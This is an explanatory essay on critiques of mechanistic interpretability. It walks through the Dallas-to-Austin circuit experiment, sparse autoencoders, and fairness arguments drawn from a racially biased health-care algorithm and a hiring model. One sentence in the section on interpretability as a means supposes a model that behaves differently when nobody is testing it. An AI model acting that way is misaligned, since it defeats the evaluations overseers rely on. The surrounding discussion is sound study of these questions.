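# Sociotechnical critiques of mechanistic interpretability

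## What mechanistic interpretability is and who its critics are

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that cause it. A neural network is a program that learns from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. To turn an input into an output, it computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The weights and activations are the model's internals. Engineers design the training procedure but not the solution it produces, so the developers of a system such as ChatGPT or Claude can observe what it does without knowing how. Much of the work on this problem belongs to AI safety, which studies misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems.

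Many of the field's critics come from research on fairness and accountability or from the social study of science. They argue that the research ignores stakeholders because it explains a model but leaves out the settings where organisations use it and the affected communities, the groups whose lives a system changes whether or not anyone consulted them. They also argue that it serves the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, by turning safety into a technical puzzle that reassures the public. Few of these critics write about mechanistic interpretability by name, so whether their criticisms apply to it depends on what its researchers do.

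### One circuit, step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe a small example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or had memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training text.

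Lindsey and colleagues began by recording activations. These are hard to interpret in raw form, since a single neuron (one of the network's basic units) usually responds to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate part of the model's computation using 30 million units that are easier to interpret, and labelled units by reading the passages that activated them. Some responded to Dallas, some to Texas, and others to the idea of a capital. The researchers then calculated how much each unit contributed to the others and to the final word, discarded the weak links and grouped units with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to Austin.

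The team's hypothesis about Claude rested on an approximation of Claude, so they tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened too, but the units that promote naming a capital barely changed, and the model named capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming units, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which units stood for California, and activated those units in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas units. The model answered "Sacramento".

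Most work in mechanistic interpretability follows some version of the same procedure. Researchers record a model's internal activity, propose a component that might explain a behaviour, intervene on that component, and check how the behaviour changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as decomposition, description and validation, and compares it to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software.

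The Dallas result is good evidence for a modest claim. The two-step route ran alongside a memorised shortcut. The researchers also did not try to explain the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### Features, circuits, sparse autoencoders and probes

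The Texas units are an example of features. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to represent one concept inside a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, add a causal condition: the pattern has to matter to the model's behaviour, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does with that concept. Many methods assume that a feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. A list of activations h is then roughly a weighted sum,

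h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. This works well for some concepts and badly for others, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation, not a law.

A circuit, such as the chain from Dallas to Austin, is a set of connected components in a model that together carry out an identifiable computation.

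Why not simply read the neurons? The usual answer is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the sharing. It breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One half, the encoder, turns the activations h into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros. The other half, the decoder D, tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

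‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second grows with the total activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. People, or other language models working for them, supply the labels afterwards by looking at what makes each entry of z light up, and Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that many of the resulting features are non-causal or illusory. (The transcoder in the Dallas experiment is a relative: it learns to reproduce what a layer computes from its input, where a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations themselves.)

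A probe is a simpler tool. Researchers train a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or gender. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention like the one in the Dallas example.

### Two communities and one name

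The tools of mechanistic interpretability are older than its name. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe the field's history as one of two communities that studied language models at the same time, with little contact for some years.

The older group developed within academic research on language processing. From 2016, its members published analyses of how networks represent linguistic structure, using probes and studies of single neurons. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics added an interpretability track.

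Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts about image classifiers that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Interpretability research in computer vision then relied mostly on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification, and confidence in those maps was falling. Olah wanted a name that would set circuit analysis apart. Researchers from the thread later moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to language models. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it continued what others were already doing in language processing.

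The newcomers did bring a different culture. Many came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk, which deeper understanding might reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics did not know this community existed. When its papers began to appear at conferences, several academics complained on social media that the newcomers were rediscovering known tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. The older community has still largely adopted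 the label "mechanistic interpretability", partly because it attracts students and grant money.

As a result, the phrase now has four meanings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish. The narrow technical meaning covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals, causal or not. The narrow cultural meaning covers whatever the community that formed around Olah's programme produces, and the broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research. The cultural meanings can lead to odd classifications. For example, a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, classed a technique as mechanistic but classed the paper he credited for it as non-mechanistic.

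This report uses "mechanistic interpretability" in the narrow technical sense. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for it: the work must study a model's internals, and it must intervene on them to establish cause and effect. A probe alone does not qualify. Some researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say would exclude most of the field's early work.

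The cultural meanings still matter to the dispute. The complaint that studying circuits leaves out stakeholders is about a technique, so if it is true, it applies to anyone who uses that technique. The complaint about serving laboratories is about a community's employers, funders and publication habits. A university linguist who traces how a model handles verb agreement may be open to the first complaint and have nothing to do with the second.

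### FAccT, STS and the word "sociotechnical"

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the main venue for research on the social harms of algorithms. It publishes work in AI ethics, the study of harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces that field to studies of systems already in use. In one, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that error rates in face analysis varied with the combination of gender and skin colour. In another, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care.

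Studies like these gave the field the term "sociotechnical". A sociotechnical approach treats an AI system as the model together with the people, institutions and rules around it. Two hospitals could run an identical model and do different amounts of harm because only one lets staff overrule its scores, and studying the model alone would not reveal that difference.

This shapes the evidence that FAccT's researchers collect. The conference's objection to mechanistic interpretability does not extend to computational research in general, since its 2027 call invites work from computer science, engineering, the humanities, law and the social sciences, and still lists algorithmic and statistical research. FAccT (2026) sorted the 325 papers selected for that year's meeting by primary focus. The largest group, with 115 papers, was evaluations and evaluation practices, which includes audits. Another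 78 papers were about people's experiences and interactions, 40 about power and practice, and 30 about law and policy. FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes one paper on the bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, and another on software that reads applicants' emotions in job interviews. A researcher in this tradition might compare a system's error rates across groups, interview the people it scores, or work out who is legally answerable for a decision.

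Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people do scientific and technical work, who pays for it, and how its results acquire authority. Its evidence typically comes from fieldwork, which includes long observation in laboratories, interviews, and close reading of documents. An STS scholar looking at the Dallas experiment would ask who decided that a simplified diagram counts as an explanation, and what the diagram was then used to justify. Saphra and Wiegreffe are computer scientists, but they do something similar when they sort papers by their authors' networks and backgrounds.

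Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 94% of those on AI safety relied on automated metrics, which a computer can calculate without asking or observing anyone. They used only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed smaller pieces of other evidence inside the papers. Their safety category also combines the interpretation of highly capable systems with work on alignment and security, so the 94% figure describes safety research in general, not mechanistic interpretability alone.

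### Where the two charges come from

The case against mechanistic interpretability draws on three bodies of writing, and only the smallest is about mechanistic interpretability.

The largest deals with explainable AI, the wider effort to explain what models do. Much of that work explains single decisions, for example by ranking the inputs that most influenced a model's rejection of a loan application. Critics ask whether the applicant can do anything with the ranking. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places mechanistic interpretability on a separate branch of explainable AI, one that produces explanations for theorists rather than non-specialists. This limits how far the criticism applies to it. Nobody designed the Dallas experiment to help a loan applicant, so it is not a defect that the experiment doesn't help one. The criticism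 applies more strongly when a company or researcher presents such work as a way of making AI accountable to the public.

A second literature criticises AI safety as a movement. Silva and Oduro draw on Ahmed and colleagues, who describe the movement as an epistemic community, a group with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funding sources, and who count interpretability researchers among its members. Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. Anyone can check the funding claim against grants and payrolls. The claim about eugenics is harder to apply to interpretability, since the older academic community used many of the same methods for reasons unrelated to existential risk; an idea's origins also do not determine whether the California swap worked.

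Few texts address mechanistic interpretability itself, and most are favourable to it. Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom work in the field, devote the last part of their review to its socio-technical problems. Williams and colleagues want researchers to work with philosophers, and give an example of what the methods miss. In it, three circuits withhold information: one hides dangerous capabilities from a regulator, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A standard analysis might flag all three as the same deceptive mechanism. Deciding which to remove requires a judgement about who is entitled to know what, which the circuit diagram does not contain. This is close to the complaint about stakeholders, but Williams and colleagues do not conclude that the research is misguided.

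Some of the angriest accusations of safety-washing (presenting work as a safety achievement when it does little to reduce risk) come from people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, not from FAccT. They share the movement's central worry but doubt that this research addresses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that the alignment community disagreed about the value of mechanistic interpretability, and allowed that its consensus might one day turn against the field.

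## The argument that studying circuits leaves out the people and institutions around a model

The complaint that circuit research ignores stakeholders is easier to assess as a claim about explanation than as a moral reproach. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) treat it as a claim about explanation in *Beyond Model Interpretability*. Both worked at Google Research when they wrote the paper, so the argument doesn't come only from outside the industry. They criticize explainable AI in general, but they discuss mechanistic interpretability by name and class it with the other "model-centric" methods because it explains a model's outputs by facts about the model.

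### Explanations as answers to why-questions

Smart and Kasirzadeh start from the idea that an explanation answers a particular why-question, so whether it is adequate depends on what the person wanted to know. If someone asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog", a map of the pixels that mattered most, around the ears and tail, may be enough. Other questions about a model's outputs concern social structure. Smart and Kasirzadeh follow the political philosopher Iris Marion Young in using this term for the institutional rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people find already in place, and that open some options to them and close others. When the answer to a question lies in social structure, even a complete and correct account of the model alone cannot supply it.

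They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and one explanation is that she wrote an original and thoughtful final exam. Several students could have earned an A with work like that if there had been no curve, but the curve meant that Mary's exam had to be the best of fifty. Someone could study her exam line by line and never discover the rule that there would be only one A.

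The exam still matters, because the curve explains why there was a single A, while the quality of Mary's work explains why she got it. Smart and Kasirzadeh's own answer combines the two, and they object to explanations that stop at the exam. They call the missing part a socio-structural explanation, which traces a model's output to the social structures that shaped its data, its target and its use.

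### The health-care algorithm

Their real case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. The study is now standard teaching material; Stoyanovich and Wood, for example, reprint it for their students of responsible data science in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

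The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, each with a risk score from the algorithm. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, a primary care doctor received their details and considered whether enrolment would help.

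Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

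The algorithm's inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. Its developers had built it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

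The bias arose because patients with similar illnesses did not have similar spending, so an accurate forecast of spending was a biased measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower per year. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant.

Cost was not an absurd choice of target. The programmes aim partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three predictors of their own, all in the same way and all without race as an input. One predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Among the top 3% of patients, the Black share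 was 14.1% for the total cost predictor and 26.7% for the chronic condition predictor. (The 46.5% from the simulation is a different measure, since it came from matching patients on recorded illness, not from a predictor.)

This experiment is good evidence that the target produced the bias, because the researchers changed the target and kept the training method the same. The reasons for the cost gap are less certain. Every patient in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. But they take these causes from other studies and don't estimate how much each contributed. Smart and Kasirzadeh's socio-structural explanation, which refers to historical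 exclusion, poor access and underinvestment in Black communities, depends on these less certain causes. It's plausible, but the evidence for it is more scattered than the evidence about the target.

### Two equally ill patients

An invented case shows why a circuit analysis could miss the problem. Anna and Beth each have four chronic conditions, and each condition requires $2,500 of care a year. Anna gets all the care she needs. Beth lives far from the clinic and can't easily take time off work, so she gets 70% of it. Their spending is

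conditions × $2,500 × share of needed care received

For Anna, this is 4 × $2,500 × 1.0 = $10,000. For Beth, it is 4 × $2,500 × 0.7 = $7,000.

A hospital trains a neural network to predict patients' spending next year and enrols everyone whose predicted spending exceeds $9,000. Suppose the predictions are perfect. The hospital enrols one patient, Anna, and passes over another, Beth. Beth would need six medical conditions to qualify, since five would bring her spending to only $8,750.

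Suppose researchers reverse-engineer this network and get everything right. They find a feature that represents the number of conditions, another that represents the past cost of the patient's care per condition, and a circuit that multiplies them. To test the explanation, they replace Beth's value for the second feature, $1,750, with Anna's value of $2,500. The prediction rises from $7,000 to $10,000, as they expected. They also look for a feature that represents race and find none.

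Their explanation of the network is complete, and it shows no fault in the circuit, which correctly computes what the hospital trained it to compute for both patients. The mistake was the hospital's decision, made before training began, to use spending as a stand-in for need. If the hospital had trained the network to predict the number of chronic conditions, Anna and Beth would both have scored four.

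*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) discusses trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, not circuits, but its distinction between an outcome and its proxy also applies to circuit analysis. An institution cares about some outcome, Y_c, such as severe health-care need. It can't measure that outcome directly, so it trains a model on a proxy, Y, such as expenditure. The proxy may be valid for one group and poor for another. Training fits the weights to Y, so inspecting the weights alone can't establish how well Y tracks Y_c for a given group; that requires evidence about the patients and their care.

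The researchers did learn that the prediction falls when a patient's past care was cheap. Someone who knew how Beth lived would see why this mattered, but only by using knowledge from outside the network.

### Abstraction traps

Five years before Smart and Kasirzadeh, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) described a family of errors that includes the hospital's, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They were criticizing research on fair machine learning, their own field, so applying their argument to circuits extends it. They begin with abstraction, the habit of treating a system as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Computer scientists who do this ignore what happens inside the box, where its inputs come from, and what people do with its outputs. Circuit researchers study the inside of the box, but they usually still ignore the sources of its inputs and the uses of its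 outputs.

Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the basic error of analysing only part of the system that has to be fair. Their example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. Its designers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds. But a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. The guarantee may not hold if judges follow the tool only some of the time, or override it more readily for some defendants than for others. Verifying the circuit that computes the score would have the same limitation, because it would not show how judges use the score.

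In the hospital study, doctors had the judge's role, and the researchers measured what they did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each percentile of the score would have made it 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have made it 26.9%. So doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, and nobody could have learned this from the model.

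People fall into the portability trap when they move a technical solution from one social setting to another. Anna and Beth's network would be harmless in a health system where everyone received the care they needed. The share in the formula would be 1.0 for every patient, so ranking people by spending would be the same as ranking them by illness. The weights and the circuit could be identical in an unequal system, but an analyst who approved the circuit in the equal system would have no grounds for approving it there.

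A formula can't settle what some social concepts mean, and Selbst and colleagues call the failure to recognise this the formalism trap. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal justice. ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. They were using different definitions of fairness, and mathematics can't determine which one a court should use. A researcher who wants to find the circuit responsible for unfair scores must first decide which scores are unfair.

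One of Selbst and colleagues' examples is more favourable to circuit research. An employer who dismisses someone because of race breaks the law, but may be able to dismiss the same person lawfully for another reason. They use this to show that procedure matters in law, whereas most technical definitions of fairness cover only outcomes. If reasons matter as well as outcomes, evidence about what caused an output inside the model could be useful, especially when two decisions look the same from outside.

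Introducing a technology also changes how people behave, which creates a problem known as the ripple effect trap. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who had the authority to run them and interpret the results. Explanations of AI can change behaviour too. Fazelpour cites research in which experts relied on an AI system more and scrutinised it less when explanations highlighted the inputs behind its output. Those explanations were not circuit diagrams, so this is only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Still, it gives hospitals reason to test how doctors respond to an explanation before assuming it will improve their decisions.

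The last of the five, the solutionism trap, is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. In a comment for *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems in place and could hide structural ones, such as many officers living outside the neighbourhoods they police. In Beth's case, the hospital could arrange transport or open an evening clinic, but someone who begins with the network is unlikely to think of either. Still, this criticises how people choose problems and doesn't identify an error in the circuit analysis. It also has less force when an organisation will use the model whatever interpretability researchers do.

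### The case for understanding the whole model

Kästner and Crook (2024), philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, also begin with what society needs from AI in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, but they conclude that it needs more research on internals. They criticize what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a particular user and situation. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn which change to the application would have led to approval. They accept that such explanations are valuable, but they argue that these don't show how the trained system works as a whole or how it will behave in a situation that nobody has tried.

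Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires researchers to understand a system's functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together. Testing is necessary, but developers usually can't test every possible input because there are too many. Kästner and Crook connect their argument to the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene in its operation.

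Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness, and that a map of important pixels could show that the label mattered but not why. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to written words for it. This finding explained the error and made similar errors predictable. CLIP was not being used for anything dangerous, but Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

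As a counterpart to the hospital case, someone might ask why an airport scanner missed a weapon with a misleading label on it. The immediate cause is in the scanner's network, though a study of airport staffing or procurement could explain why the airport bought a scanner with this flaw.

Their evidence that researchers can understand a whole system is weaker. The main case study is the work by Chris Olah and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1, in which they found a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five early layers. The researchers traced how simple edge detectors combined into lines and then into curves, and tested the curve neurons on synthetic images to rule out that they responded only to particular curved objects. In a more demanding test, they used their explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its responses closely resembled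 those of the original. But the explanation covered only one function in the classifier's early layers. Lindsey and colleagues, working on a much larger language model, could explain only part of what it did. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the work takes a lot of time, skill and money, and suggest that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

The phrase "the system as a whole" is also ambiguous. For Kästner and Crook, the whole is the trained model, while for Selbst and colleagues it includes the judge and the court. A complete account of the model could therefore leave out most of the system that Selbst and colleagues have in mind.

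Kästner and Crook anticipate the objection that mechanistic interpretability won't predict how AI behaves in social settings, and that this behavior is what matters once people use it. They concede that it can't predict all the effects of using a model in a particular place, and say they are not presenting it as a panacea. But they argue that it gives more general insight than a collection of separate methods, and that the ability to intervene on a model may help people control it after deployment.

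With that concession, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Smart and Kasirzadeh call model-centric explanations valuable and say that socio-structural ones are not always useful or applicable. Their argument shows that circuit analysis is not enough to answer some questions, including why a hospital passed over sicker Black patients. It doesn't show that circuit analysis is useless, even for questions about injustice.

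### Finding the proxy

One reason is that people don't always choose a model's proxies. In the hospital case, the developers had chosen cost as the target, so Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the proxy without tracing any internal computation. But a network trained on a company's past hiring decisions might come to rely on something that nobody selected or wrote down. By studying its internals, researchers could find out what that was, and intervene to check that the network really used it. (Experiments on reducing bias through internals test how well this works in practice.)

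Smart and Kasirzadeh invent a hiring example that shows how the two kinds of explanation fit together, although they use it to argue for the socio-structural kind. A model for choosing senior executives keeps recommending men. The standard explanation for its preference for one man over one woman is that he has more experience. His ten years of leadership in technology add 0.4 to his score, while her seven years add 0.2 to hers. Auditors then find that 85% of the executives in the company's historical data were men, and that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Of the women, 40% had gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps averaged one year.

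On these figures, the gap penalty costs women about 0.10 points on average and men about 0.01. The penalty is a fact about the model's computation, and the right kind of analysis of its internals could uncover it. The difference in how often women and men take career breaks is a fact about families and employers. The auditors need both to explain the result. (A candidate who wants to challenge her rejection needs something more, including someone with the power to reverse it.)

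They also criticize the model for leaving out where candidates live, even though caring responsibilities often restrict women to jobs near home. An analyst could confirm from the model's internals that location plays no part in the score, but would have little reason to check without knowing how care limits people's choice of work.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's proposed remedies also draw on both kinds of knowledge. The company could require a person to review any candidate whom the model ranks lower mainly because of career gaps. It could add 500 profiles of successful executives who had taken such breaks, at least half of them women, to the training data. It could also give credit for varied careers, or let continuous experience add no more than 0.2 to a score. Choosing that limit sensibly requires knowing how much continuous experience added before.

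## The argument that safety has been reduced to a technical problem

The hiring example required both people who understood the model and people who understood why women take career breaks. Many critics say that governments and AI companies now treat safety as a job for people who understand models. Their complaint combines three claims: that making interpretability a goal narrows the solutions people consider; that treating safety as a property of a model leaves out questions about who deploys the model, for what purpose and with whose consent; and that a technical framing gives authority to people with technical skills and access to models. One can accept any of these without the others, and each needs its own evidence. Most of the critics write about explainable AI or AI safety in general.

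### Interpretability as a means to something else

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), a paper on machine learning in general, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people ask for interpretable AI because they want something else, such as fairness or privacy. Interpretability is then a means to those goals and should be weighed against other means. Pedeferri (2021) summarises the paper under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

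The hospital case from the previous section supports her argument. A hospital that asks how to make its model interpretable will compare explanation methods, but it has more options if it asks how to give equally ill patients an equal chance of extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias and a less biased prediction target without studying any model's internals.

Krishnan also objects that the word "interpretability" is unclear. It could refer to understanding a prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. A causal account of a network doesn't justify its predictions. She compares it to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Every detail could be correct, and the listener still wouldn't know whether the answer was good. But she says her paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

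Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can accept most of this. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a particular decision, as many older methods do, from explaining how it solves a whole class of problems, which is their aim. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Their goals include monitoring a system for dangerous reasoning, changing its behaviour, improving its training and extracting scientific knowledge from it. So they also treat interpretability as a means to an end. Krishnan's worry about narrowing still partly applies, because every goal they list starts with a model.

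Kästner and Crook want mechanistic interpretability on the list of options because people choose better when they can see the full range of strategies, a reason Krishnan could share. How much the goal of interpretability narrows the search for solutions depends on the problem. There are good alternatives to studying a model's internals for unequal access to care, but they are harder to name for a model that might behave differently when nobody is testing it.

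### Safety as a property of a model

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a broader argument in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says the article argues against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the wider systems that AI belongs to. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, adds that Lazar and Nelson think the technical agenda can't settle what accountability to demand from AI companies. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes their article: "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential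 dangers of advanced AI".

That sentence is compatible with a good deal of technical work. Lazar helped organise a November 2023 workshop that brought safety and ethics researchers together. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports his view that the best hope is to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

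Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of a model alone. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. The system includes the model, its interface, its operators, the people subject to its decisions and the organisation's aims. Dobbe also separates safety from reliability. The network in the invented hospital example shows the difference, since it forecast both patients' spending perfectly and still led the hospital to pass over Beth.

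Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts, which concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk. The report acknowledges that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe takes this as a sign that the framing is wrong, because technical measures typically aren't meant to deal with context, though a technical researcher could take it as a reason to build better tests. He also notes that the report mentions system safety approaches at the start of its part on reducing risk, but leaves them out of its executive summary and recommendations.

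People also disagree about what "safe" means in a given setting. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness of the term, and that people have to deliberate about the politics of development and the context of use.

Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, makes the most pointed version of this argument in *AI Safety* (2024). He concludes that around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments mostly used "AI safety" to mean software that works as expected, resists hackers and does no visible harm. He gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to her gender or race. The software may have passed its tests, and nobody has hacked it. If the system gives no reasons, she can't show what happened, and the developer can keep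 calling it safe. Deepak P fears that predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and pay algorithms tuned to a platform's profits could continue under the label "safe AI".

He distinguishes transparency about code and training data, about the objectives an organisation builds into a system, and about the reasons for each decision, and he says the safety debate has hardly touched any of them. Mechanistic interpretability complicates this claim because it is an effort within AI safety to make models more visible. But it exposes the mechanism a network has learned. This could help the rejected applicant if researchers found a stand-in for gender inside the model and someone told her about it. A hospital or employer, by contrast, usually knows what objective it trained a model on and can disclose it without any research on internals.

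A hypothetical delivery company might train a network to predict the lowest pay each driver will accept, and then offer that amount. Researchers might find features for the driver's recent refusals and hours worked, and show by intervening on them that they determine the offer. They could correctly report that the network works as the company intended, with nothing hidden. Drivers might find the report useful in a dispute. But examining the network's weights can't show whether the drivers agreed to the scheme or whether a company should set pay this way.

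One reply is that technical work can be necessary without being sufficient, and that different fields do different parts of the work, so the researchers who trace the pay circuit needn't also be experts in employment law. This is a good defence of the researchers and is compatible with Lazar's remarks, but it is a weaker defence of an institution that funds the circuit analysis and never consults employment lawyers.

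Another reply is to widen the concept of safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, should be judged on its merits. The delivery company's pay scheme would then count as a safety problem if it harmed drivers, and Deepak P would be objecting to how governments use the word. Dobbe's objection would still apply, because a laboratory could add discrimination to its list of harms but look for it only inside the model.

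### Who counts as an expert

In September 2023, two months before its summit, the UK government published the first progress report of its Frontier AI Taskforce, set up to address risks from the most advanced models. The report called technical evaluations critical and said the taskforce was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*.

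Vallor and Luger's examples come from older technologies. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. The designers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, failed to make them accurate on darker skin, so the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels during the COVID pandemic. Both errors were partly technical, and so are the remedies, which include better dummies and recalibrated sensors. The examples therefore support bringing more kinds of people into technical work rather than doing less of it, and Vallor and Luger say that the government needs a great deal of technical expertise.

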